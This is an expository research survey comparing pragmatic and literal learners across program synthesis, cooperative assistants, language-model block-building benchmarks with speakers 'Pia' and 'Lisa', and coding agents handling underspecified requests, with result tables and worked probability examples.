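In the first of two training phases, the teacher practises alone. A naive teacher earns reward only for reaching its goals. A pedagogic teacher also applies the formula to its own moves whenever it succeeds, and earns a bonus if the formula picks out the goal it was pursuing. When two goals were easy to confuse, the naive teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and the pedagogic teacher 9%.

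The second phase repeats a cycle:

1. The teacher picks a goal and demonstrates it.
2. The learner infers the goal, and the teacher tells it whether it is right.
3. If it is right, the learner stores the demonstration. Otherwise it discards it.
4. The learner tries to reach the goal it inferred, then trains on its own attempts and the stored demonstrations.

A literal learner does only this. A pragmatic learner also earns a bonus when it reaches its goal and can infer that goal from its own moves. The score below is the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner identifies, multiplied by its success rate at reaching goals.

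| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The gains are largest when demonstrations are scarce, though even 100 per goal means 3,500 in total. With 100 per goal, changing only the learner adds 0.37 to the lowest score, and changing only the teacher adds 0.16. With 1,000 per goal, these gains shrink to 0.03 and 0.06, so changing the teacher helps more.

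Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' pragmatic learner differs from the L1 of the ladder. Its bonus makes its *own* behaviour easier to interpret, and they acknowledge that it has no model of the teacher's policy, so it cannot reason about what a helpful teacher would have done instead. Its success with a naive teacher therefore need not contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, which puts the pairing of a pragmatic learner with a naive teacher last.

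That helps because the learner infers another agent's goal from what it would do itself. Suppose early in training it would make a move with probability 0.5 under one goal and 0.4 under another. Seeing the teacher make that move raises its belief in the first goal from 50% to only 56%. If the bonus pushes the two probabilities apart, to 0.8 and 0.1, the same move raises its belief to 89%. The teacher doesn't have to be trying to inform anyone, but its habits must resemble the learner's. Here the two robots had the same kind of body and neural network. A person's habits might differ enough that pushing the probabilities apart would make the robot confidently wrong.

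The bonus may also help simply by rewarding success, since the learner must reach its goal to earn it. With a naive teacher and 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner reached 85% of its goals, compared with 50% for the literal learner. Giving another learner the same bonus for success alone would separate the two effects. Either way, the experiment does not refute the case for literal reading, because neither learner assumes that it is being taught.

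An earlier toy experiment, in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), used "pragmatic" in a third sense. A tutor draws two balls from a bucket in which purple balls are the most common, and some combinations of orange and pink balls produce a sound. If the tutor's choices look improbable five times in a row, the pragmatic learner concludes that they are deliberate and that purple balls are irrelevant to the goals. This is closer to L1, because the learner draws a conclusion from what the tutor leaves out. This inference helped when the tutor was pedagogic. However, a tutor who only wanted the sound would also avoid purple balls, so the learner can use this rule to tell that the choices are deliberate, but not that they are meant to teach.

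### Programs that fit the examples

Program synthesis comes closer to the ladder's L1. In programming by example, a user gives a few example inputs and outputs, and a synthesiser searches for a program that fits them. Usually, many programs do. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned to turn "Richard Feynman" into "Mr Feynman" and then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram", because its built-in bias against fixed text had led it to copy the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard".

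Designers often handle this ambiguity by hand-coding better preferences into the synthesiser. Pu and colleagues instead derived the preferences from RSA, treating programs as the possible meanings and examples as the utterances. Their pragmatic synthesiser favours the program for which an informative user would have been most likely to choose the examples given.

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the arithmetic. The programs are regular expressions, patterns that a string of characters either matches or doesn't. "Some" here means one or more.

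| String | A single 0 | Some 0s, then one 1 | Two 0s, then some 1s | Some 0s, then any number of 1s or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | matches | – | – | matches |
| 01 | – | matches | – | matches |
| 001 | – | matches | matches | matches |
| 00 | – | – | – | matches |

Suppose the user types 01. Two patterns match, so a literal synthesiser gives each a probability of 1/2. The pragmatic synthesiser also considers the other strings the user could have typed:

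- A user who wants "some 0s, then one 1" can type 01 or 001. The literal synthesiser's belief in that pattern would be 1/2 or 1/3, so she types 01 with probability 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 3/5.
- A user who wants the broadest pattern can type any of the four strings. The literal beliefs are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 7/3, so she types 01 with probability 1/2 ÷ 7/3 = 3/14.

The pragmatic synthesiser therefore gives the narrower pattern a probability of 3/5 ÷ (3/5 + 3/14) = 14/19, or 74%. Someone who wanted the broadest pattern would more often have typed 00, which no other pattern matches.

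As in the interval game, a learner can also assume only that the example was picked at random, here from the strings in the table that match the user's pattern.

| String typed | Likeliest pattern | Belief if the synthesiser only rules out | If it assumes a random matching string | If it assumes a helpful user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Some 0s, then one 1 | 50% | 67% | 74% |
| 0 | A single 0 | 50% | 80% | 82% |
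| 001 | Two 0s, then some 1s | 33% | 57% | 65% |

For each string, at least 70% of the improvement comes from the random-string assumption. The user studies mostly compare the pragmatic synthesiser with one that only rules programs out and picks at random from the rest, so some of the pragmatic synthesiser's advantage may not depend on assuming a helpful teacher, as with Ouyang and Frank's rules about text.

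### What people could communicate

In their 2020 experiment, Pu and colleagues asked 48 people to get a synthesiser to recreate ten patterns of chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. People placed one symbol at a time and saw the synthesiser's guess after each one. They needed an average of 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic version than with the literal one, and 77% found the pragmatic version easier to work with. Some described marking opposite corners of a pattern for the pragmatic synthesiser, whereas for the literal one they also had to place pebbles outside the pattern to show where it ended.

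The researchers also simulated a user who followed the RSA speaker's rule. For this user, the literal synthesiser did not need significantly more symbols than the pragmatic one, presumably because the rule selects examples that a literal listener can understand. Real people were significantly less efficient than the simulated user with the literal synthesiser. Pu and colleagues infer that people intuitively expect a pragmatic listener. That would be a reason to build one even if people do not teach exactly as the model predicts. However, the comparison covers only ten patterns.

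They also tested a synthesiser with a hand-written preference for patterns with fewer non-pebble symbols. With the simulated user, it needed 3.8 symbols on average, and the pragmatic synthesiser needed 3.3. The pragmatic version's remaining advantage was small, even with the kind of user it was built to expect.

Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, varied what users could say. Their 30 participants described patterns of 0s and 1s to both kinds of synthesiser. The half who could give only matching strings succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the pragmatic synthesiser and 29 of 60 with the literal one. In some of the failures, they had run out of matching strings.

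The other participants could also give strings that did *not* match, and the gap in success disappeared, with 59 of 60 attempts succeeding with the pragmatic synthesiser and 58 of 60 with the literal one. A user who can rule out a broad pattern with a counterexample does not need the synthesiser to infer that she would have chosen different examples for it. The pragmatic synthesiser still saved effort, as people gave it about 3.1 examples per task over the whole study, compared with 5.5 for the literal one.

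These studies suit a pragmatic learner well. Every user was deliberately communicating a program, so none resembled the naive teacher. Users could also see a wrong guess immediately and add an example to correct it. A household robot that misreads a single demonstration may not get such a correction.

### The cost of considering every alternative

An exact pragmatic synthesiser has to work out, for every program the user might want, how informative each possible example would have been. This means checking each example against all the programs, so the work grows with the number of examples times the square of the number of programs. The grid task has 17,976 distinct patterns and 343 possible examples, so a direct calculation takes about 111 billion checks to interpret a single symbol.

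In 2020, Pu and colleagues reduced the computation by storing in advance which programs fit each example and which examples fit each program. A pattern fits only 49 of the 343 examples, one for each square, so the synthesiser can skip the rest. This loses no accuracy but still requires a complete list of programs and examples. To keep their synthesiser responsive, Vaithilingam and colleagues limited it to 350 patterns and to strings of at most ten digits.

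For a single example, the recursion turns out to be unnecessary once someone has done it in advance. Give the four patterns in the small table above these fixed scores:

| Pattern | Score |
|---|---|
| Two 0s, then some 1s | 3 |
| A single 0 | 2 |
| Some 0s, then one 1 | 1.2 |
| Some 0s, then any number of 1s or none | 0.43 |

Each pattern has a score, which is 1 divided by the sum of the literal synthesiser's beliefs in that pattern across all the strings. Patterns that a user has few good ways to convey therefore score highest. The pragmatic synthesiser's belief in a pattern that matches the string is the pattern's score divided by the total for all matching patterns. After 01, its belief in "some 0s, then one 1" is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.43), or 74%, as before.

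Pu and colleagues prove that a fixed ranking like this exists for a single example at any depth of recursion, if each example either fits a program or doesn't. Each round of reasoning multiplies each row and each column of the table by its own constant. A row's constant is the same for all the programs that compete to explain that example, so only the column constants affect their order. A pragmatic learner and a literal learner with the right prior therefore reach the same conclusions in this setting, and an observer could not tell from their answers which one was reasoning about a teacher.

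With several examples, the exact synthesiser may rank program A above program B for one set and B above A for another, so no single ranking can always reproduce its choices. Pu and colleagues therefore use an approximate ranking. They run the slow exact synthesiser in advance on simulated users and record how it ranks the programs. They then fit one overall ranking to those records, either by repeatedly swapping pairs of programs or by training a small neural network to score them. At run time, a fast synthesiser finds programs that fit the examples and picks the highest-ranked one. This was more than 100 times faster than exact reasoning.

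To measure how much accuracy the shortcut loses, they replayed examples that people had given in the two earlier studies. The figures are the share of attempts in which each synthesiser found the intended program.

| Replayed examples | Literal | Ranking by swaps | Ranking by neural network | Exact pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, given to a literal synthesiser | 64% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
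| Grid patterns, given to a pragmatic synthesiser | 15% | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Regular expressions, given to a literal synthesiser | 28% | 82% | 35% | 88% |
| Regular expressions, given to a pragmatic synthesiser | 13% | 68% | 28% | 82% |

The better ranking comes close to exact reasoning in most rows, but which method is better depends on the task. The neural network relied on having many grid patterns to learn from and did badly with only 350 regular expressions. A designer who chose the wrong method would lose most of the benefit.

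In the comparison between literal and exact synthesisers, the records tend to favour the synthesiser people were addressing, because they stopped giving examples once it had found the program. The rows with examples given to a literal synthesiser are therefore the harder test for the pragmatic one, which did better there too. People's examples were informative in the way the pragmatic synthesiser assumes, even when they were given to a literal one.

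Pu and colleagues also tested a ranking with eight people on a set of 3,500 regular expressions, which was too many for exact reasoning in real time. People succeeded in 94% of attempts with the ranking and 66% with the literal synthesiser.

Another shortcut is to split a program into parts. In *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) treated each grid pattern as a set of separate choices, such as the position of its left edge, and reasoned about each choice as if it were independent. Comparing seven possible left edges takes far less computation than comparing 17,976 patterns. Their synthesiser did about as well as the exact pragmatic one with simulated helpful users but worse with examples from people, possibly because those people had adapted to the exact version as they went along. A version that replaced part of the calculation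 with a neural network did worse still, and the researchers suspect that its small errors multiplied when it combined the parts.

When there are too many programs to list, even in advance, RSA can be run on a sample of them. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) used one neural network to propose examples for a program and another to propose programs for a set of examples. For each training program, they sampled candidate examples and rival programs, built a small table from them, and used RSA to pick the most informative example. They trained both networks on the results and repeated the process. The finished synthesiser does no recursive reasoning in use.

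Eleven people tested the synthesiser on more realistic regular expressions, giving it up to ten examples of each. It found the intended expression 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the literal network it started from. A network trained on 400 sets of examples written by people reached 59%, which is within the synthesiser's margin of error. GPT-3.5, a language model of that period, reached only 7% when the researchers replayed the same examples to it.

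In one case, a user who wanted a 4 followed by at least two As gave a 4 followed by a long row of As. The literal network guessed "at least one A". The trained one guessed correctly, which is consistent with the inference that a user who meant to allow "4A" would have shown it. But the training tables contain only the alternatives that the two networks propose, so the synthesiser cannot learn from an omission if neither network proposes the relevant alternative.

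Both the ranking and the trained network also fix the assumption about the user in advance. The mixed learner on the lawn could become more literal after discovering that its teacher was naive, but a synthesiser built on one model of the user would need a second ranking or more training to do the same.

### Instructions as part of a shared plan

An assistant can also avoid recursion by assuming that the person has a plan for both of them. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduces an assistant that models a person as choosing a goal, planning what she and the assistant should each do to reach it, and then mentioning a few of the main steps. For each possible goal, the assistant calculates how well the resulting plan explains her words and actions. A language model estimates how likely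 her wording is, given the steps she might be asking for.

In a simulated home, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the plates suggest she wants three of each. In another scene, on a grid where locked doors block the way to coloured gems, she asks for one red key, but the gem she wants is behind two red doors, so the assistant brings two keys.

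The assistant infers the person's goal from her actions alone. If it also treated its own behaviour as part of her plan, its inaction so far would suggest that her goal needed no help, and it might keep standing still.

The table gives results for 30 problems with keys and gems. The literal assistant follows the instruction in the easiest way that fits the wording. Plan length is relative to the full assistant's.

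| Assistant | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help that it gave | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from words and actions | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Infers the goal from words only | 90% | 83% | 1.26 |
| Infers the goal from actions only | 43% | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal | 65% | 54% | 1.55 |
| Human participants | 83% | 85% | – |

The largest improvement over the literal assistant comes from inferring what goal would make the instruction sensible. The person's actions then help resolve ambiguities in her words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this pragmatic, but their model of the speaker picks at random which of the main steps to mention rather than choosing the clearest request. The assistant therefore learns nothing from the clearer requests she could have made but didn't. On the ladder, this assistant is closer to the goal-inferring L0 than to L1, and the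 literal assistant is the kind that only follows orders.

The person in these tests was also simulated, and normally acted on the kind of joint plan that the assistant expected. Judgements from 100 human participants give the model some independent support. Their average ratings of what the person wanted correlated at 0.93 with the assistant's beliefs, and their choices of how to help correlated at 0.96 with the assistant's choices.

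Assuming a shared plan means the assistant and the person don't need layers of reasoning about each other, but the assistant still lists every goal the person might have. This is practical with four gems or a dozen household tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect the method to fail when there are many possible goals, plans and commands, and suggest focusing on a sample of the most likely ones. The assistant also can't ask the person what she meant. When she tells it to unlock a red door and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

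## Whether language models adjust to literal and cooperative speakers

A large language model can ask a person what she meant, and its designers don't have to list the goals she might have. It learns how to interpret requests from text, most of which people wrote for readers who could fill in what was left out. That training doesn't include an explicit model of a teacher. A language model might therefore fill gaps by default, even when the speaker is literal and implies nothing by what she leaves out.

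### Pia and Lisa

Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether models can drop this habit when it stops working. The model builds structures from coloured blocks on a grid, following written instructions from two speakers called Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, of which eight are complete and 12 leave out a colour or the number of blocks. For example, a speaker may ask for a stack of three green blocks and then for a yellow stack beside it, without saying how high the yellow stack is.

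The natural inference is that the missing detail matches the structure just built, so the yellow stack should also be three blocks high. This inference is always right for Pia but right for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, although the details Lisa does give are reliable. After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker intended, so it can learn which speaker's missing details can be inferred this way.

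Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In the first experiment, each model went through 30 sessions with both speakers and rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after every build. On complete instructions, all three built more than 95% of the structures correctly and gave average ratings above 3.85 with either speaker. The speaker mattered only when an instruction left out a detail. The confidence figures below come from the researchers' regression.

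| Model | Followed the context with Pia | Followed the context with Lisa | Confidence with Pia | Confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 3.36 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 3.35 | 3.25 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less confident about what they had inferred beyond what Lisa said, but still treated her statements as true. Claude's confidence hardly changed.

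Claude also followed the context equally often with both speakers, which was probably the better choice. A stack on this grid can have two to five blocks. If the context gives the right height one time in three with Lisa, and the other three heights are equally likely, each of those is right only two times in nine, so the contextual height is still the best single guess. A sensible builder would keep choosing it but become much less sure of it. Claude kept choosing it without becoming much less sure, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini lost confidence but also made more random guesses.

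The models also differed in how they changed over time. GPT-5.1's confidence, much like people's, fell as it gained experience with Lisa and was high with Pia. Gemini often guessed with Lisa, and when Pia came second, its trust never fully recovered.

When the models compared the two speakers at the end of a session, all of them found Pia easier to follow. They said this was because Lisa left out more, but each speaker had left out 12 details. This mistake leads to the wrong policy, because a model that thinks Lisa leaves out more has a reason to expect more omissions from her but no reason to rely on Pia's.

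These three models may adapt better than most. Bila and colleagues chose them after a pilot, partly because the models' confidence dropped when instructions were ambiguous. They left out Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1, which built about as accurately but gave top confidence ratings throughout.

### When a question is worth its cost

In the second experiment, a benchmark called Build What I Mean, the models could ask one question about each instruction instead of rating their confidence. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. Another language model gave short, consistently correct answers. In a pilot without the penalty for questions, models had asked about almost every missing detail, so their questions were no evidence of whom they trusted.

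The best policy follows from the scoring. Let c be the probability that the builder's guess about a missing detail is right. If the builder makes no other mistakes, guessing earns on average

10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10

points, and asking earns 10 − 5 = 5. Guessing is therefore better only when 20c − 10 is more than 5, which means that c must be above 75%. With Pia, the contextual guess is always right and earns 10 points, so a question wastes 5. With Lisa, it is right a third of the time and loses 3.3 points on average, so a question is worth 8.3 points more than a guess. A good player never asks Pia anything and always asks Lisa about missing details.

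The builder has to work out which speaker is which, but this can be quick. Suppose it starts with even odds that a new speaker is like Pia or like Lisa. The contextual guess is then right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the builder should ask. If the answer fits the context, the odds rise to 3 to 1 that the speaker is like Pia. The next guess is right with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6, which is high enough for the builder to stop asking. One answer that doesn't fit the context shows that the speaker is like Lisa. This builder scores 5 points less with Pia and about 4 less with Lisa than a builder that knows the speakers from the start.

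The first three rows of the table show the points a builder would earn in a session of 40 instructions if it made no other mistakes. The real models' points are calculated from their accuracy and the number of questions they asked.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
| Asks about every missing detail | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
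| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

None of the models came close to asking only Lisa. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had differed most between the speakers, asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly everything. Claude asked Lisa slightly more often than Pia, although its confidence had differed least between them. Bila and colleagues conclude that models' ratings can reflect a speaker's unreliability, but that models fail to use this information when they act.

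Ranking the models by points also changes their order. Gemini is well ahead of GPT-5.1 on accuracy, the measure Bila and colleagues report. But Gemini's extra correct structures earned it 100 points per session, while its extra questions reduced its score by 117.5, so it finished behind GPT-5.1, which hardly ever asked. Questions to Pia accounted for about 59 of the points lost. In the first experiment, Gemini had filled in Pia's details correctly 88.8% of the time, above the 75% threshold, so it could have relied on its own inferences.

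Gemini also made errors that had little to do with either speaker. It asked about almost every missing detail and received correct answers, but still built 14% of the structures wrongly, compared with fewer than 5% when it had complete instructions in the first experiment. Overall accuracy in this benchmark therefore depends on how carefully a model builds and how well it judges when to ask.

The samples are small, with only four sessions for each model and 168 questions in all. GPT-5.1's average of 0.25 reflects a single question, which it asked Pia. Claude's preference for asking Lisa is a difference of 38 questions to 34. These numbers are enough to show that no model followed the best policy, but not to rank the models by how much they adjusted.

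A rating of 2.75 out of 4 is not a probability, so GPT-5.1 may have been more than 75% confident in its guesses for Lisa. If so, its actions matched its beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. Asking models for a percentage in the same session in which they can ask questions would distinguish the two explanations. Either way, GPT-5.1 kept guessing even though the feedback showed that two-thirds of the contextual guesses were wrong with Lisa.

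### People with the same two speakers

Bila and colleagues compare the models with people who built from the same instructions. When Lisa left something out, people's confidence fell more than any model's. People also asked questions about 37.1% of Lisa's instructions, compared with 27.5% of Pia's.

These figures may overstate how well people did. They cover only the 40 participants who asked at least one question. The other half of the sample never asked anything, much like GPT-5.1. People also played under different rules, since they lost no points for asking a question and got no answer. Their questions show when they felt unsure, but not whether they would have given up points for an answer.

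Even the people who asked questions fell far short of the best policy. They asked Lisa about 7.4 questions and Pia about 5.5. Under the models' rules, the questions to Pia would have lost them 27.5 points for details they could have inferred. People adjusted to the speaker moderately more than the models did, asking Lisa 35% more questions than they asked Pia, compared with 12% more for Claude and 2% more for Gemini.

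An earlier experiment suggests that people usually lower their confidence before they change their interpretation. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people guess which of three shapes a speaker meant, first with one speaker and then with another. One speaker chose her messages to be informative, and the other picked true messages at random. When a message fitted two shapes, the informative speaker always meant the one that a pragmatic listener would infer, and the random speaker meant it two times in three. Participants mostly chose that shape with both speakers, but their confidence rose with the informative speaker and fell with the random one. Keeping the same choice with less confidence was a good response to the random speaker, who still meant that shape more often than not.

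People can also stop making an inference altogether, as listeners did with the speaker who used adjectives such as "tall" without a contrast. But Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, reports that some people in the shape and block-building games didn't adapt to their speakers at all. Her model explains the differences among those who did adapt by what they expected of speakers beforehand and how much they carried over from one speaker to the next. Gemini's lasting distrust after meeting Lisa resembles an extreme case of this carry-over, which Bila and colleagues found to be unusual in people.

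People also show a gap between judgement and behaviour. In another of Mayn's experiments, participants rated ChatGPT's pragmatic abilities very highly, but they drew fewer inferences from ambiguous messages when they thought ChatGPT had sent them than when they thought another adult had. Mayn suggests that people may put less effort into interpreting a machine's messages, possibly because they are less certain that it is cooperating.

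### Learning words from terse speakers

A language model that learns from text written for pragmatic readers could confuse what words mean with what readers usually infer from them. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* examines this with a neural network much smaller than a language model, which learns colour and shape words from a simulated speaker. In each round, the speaker describes an image in one or two words, and the network must pick that image from a set.

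One speaker plans for a literal listener and the other for a pragmatic one. The second can use fewer words and still be understood. With four other images present, it averages 1.09 words, compared with 1.24 for the first.

Terse messages can mislead a literal learner about what words mean. Suppose the set contains a red circle and a red square, and the speaker says "red" to mean the circle because "square" would have picked out the other one. A literal learner that is then told the speaker meant the circle adjusts its idea of "red" to fit the circle better and the square worse, although both are equally red. A pragmatic learner can attribute the choice of word to the speaker's reasoning and keep its idea of "red" unchanged.

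The table shows how often each kind of learner then picked the right image out of five. The test always used the fuller speaker.

| Learner | Learned from the fuller speaker | Learned from the terser speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Both learners were 1.6 points more accurate after learning from the fuller speaker than from the terser one. Reasoning about the speaker raised accuracy by 4.1 points with either speaker. Most of that benefit seems to arise during learning, because when the researchers added the reasoning only at the test to a network that had learned literally, its accuracy rose by 0.1 points with the fuller speaker and 0.7 with the terser one.

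The sizes of these effects are weak evidence about large language models, because the vocabulary is tiny and the speakers follow the RSA formula exactly. But the experiment shows how training without a model of the speaker could lead a learner to confuse what words mean with what listeners infer from them. The block-building results suggest that this hasn't happened completely in GPT-5.1 and Gemini, because Lisa's misleading omissions lowered the models' confidence only where they had filled in missing information.

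### Adding explicit reasoning about the speaker

If language models lack a teacher model, a designer can try to supply one. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) combines language models with RSA in a party game about scales such as hot to cold. The speaker sees a target number from 0 to 100 and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. On a scale where 100 is the cold end, one person gave the clue "early winter" for a target of 70, and people's guesses averaged 76.3.

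The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people for 100 problems. They then tested models including Llama 3, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them in three ways: with a direct prompt, with a prompt to think step by step, and with RSA added to either prompt. In the RSA version, the language model serves as the literal listener and also suggests other clues the speaker could have given.

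As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy with only a direct prompt. Thinking step by step helped, but RSA brought no significant improvement. The researchers propose two reasons. The models' step-by-step reasoning often already compared the clue with alternatives, so RSA added little. The models also assigned nearly all the probability to a few numbers, whereas people's guesses were more spread out.

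A listener that starts out nearly certain of one reading is unlikely to change its guess after considering the alternative clues. Suppose, with invented figures, that considering them triples the odds of a second reading. A listener that started with 60% on the first reading and 40% on the second would now give the second 67% and change its guess. If it started with 98% and 2%, the second would rise only to about 6%. That listener would also rarely have a reason to ask a question, because in the block-building game guessing is better than asking whenever the guess has a probability above 75%.

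RSA was much more useful when the models gave the clues. The model proposed 32 clues, and RSA favoured those that would lead a simulated listener to the target. The table shows the average distance between the guess and the target for clues from Qwen3 32B, grouped by guesser. Smaller distances are better.

| Listener | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with RSA | Step by step | Step by step with RSA | Human clues |
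|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

With a direct prompt, adding RSA cut the error by 47% when the listener was Qwen3, by 35% when it was Llama 3 and by 23% when the listeners were people. The simulated listener that selected the clues was also Qwen3, so the method chose clues that suited Qwen3 best. For Llama 3 and people, the speaker's model of the listener was therefore misspecified. People understood one another's clues better than any of the model's.

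Each problem in *On the Same Wavelength?* is a single exchange, so the study doesn't test whether a model can learn that a particular partner gives poor clues. The results suggest that this kind of explicit reasoning helps language models more as teachers than as learners.

Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *CRAFT*, also found that models have weaknesses as speakers. Three models each see one wall of a block structure and must tell a fourth how to build it. *CRAFT* isolates the speakers' contribution by giving the builder a list of moves known to make progress. Across 15 models, stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to better coordination, and better messages from individual speakers did not guarantee a better structure. Each speaker has to work out what the builder still needs after hearing from the others, which is harder than describing clearly what it sees.

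### Requests with missing requirements

Coding assistants face the same choice between guessing and asking in ordinary work. *ClarEval* (2026) makes each of 750 programming problems ambiguous in three ways, such as by removing its goal, and tests whether assistants ask useful questions. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) applies a similar test to whole projects built from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the entire design instead of a single function.

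Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* that in much of this work, the user has all the missing information and the assistant only has to ask for it. They instead study users who don't know what they have left out. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that the payments that timed out had usually gone through, so an agent that does only what it was told will charge those customers twice.

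OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than those Bila and colleagues tested, and Liu and colleagues tested one of them, GPT-5.6-Sol. Their benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover the rest from the project's code, its records or the way it runs. A simulated user tests what the agent submits and reports problems, and the agent may submit up to four times.

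Partial instructions lowered the success rates of eight leading models by 53 to 67 percentage points compared with full instructions, with GPT-5.6-Sol's rate falling by 53. Neither error reports over four submissions nor a mode in which the agent plans before acting closed the gap.

The drop is large partly because a task counts as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements. An agent that meets each one independently with probability 95% succeeds in 77% of tasks. At 70% per requirement, it succeeds in only 17%, so a 25-point drop on each requirement lowers the success rate by 60 points.

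The researchers also compared two prompts. One told the agent to treat the instruction as the complete specification and infer nothing further, which makes it the obedient kind of literal learner. The other told it to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project. The second prompt raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points, but the same agents still met more requirements when given full instructions. Many of the remaining failures came from how agents used evidence. Some fixed the case the user had reported but missed the general rule behind it. Others never opened the record that would have answered the question, or ran a test and ignored the result.

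Pia's omissions are informative because she leaves out only what her listener can infer. The shop owner doesn't mention double charges because she isn't aware of them, so her silence is no more informative than the missing penalty for lava was. Asking works with Lisa, who always has the answer, but the shop owner can't state a requirement she has never thought of, so the agent has to look at the records instead.

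This test rewards agents for going beyond the instruction but does little to measure whether they go too far. The score counts how many of the five requirements an agent meets, so adding unwanted features lowers it only if they break one of those requirements. Real users may object to such features even when they break nothing.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 conversations between users and coding agents for gaps like these and found that 56% of the opening instructions lacked something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. For the other 48%, an agent would have had to ask the user or wait to be told, however well it understood the project.

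Carefully written and reviewed instructions can also have gaps. *TestJack* (2026) audits coding benchmarks, including DeepSWE, the source of Liu and colleagues' software tasks. It classes a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models that pass the task skip it. By that rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts (25.7%) are underspecified. Liu and colleagues rewrote their tasks and had experts check them, so their versions may not share these faults. But a model that fails such a task in its original form may have read the prompt in another reasonable way. For one of the faulty prompts, *TestJack* concludes that adding a sentence and an example would remove the ambiguity.
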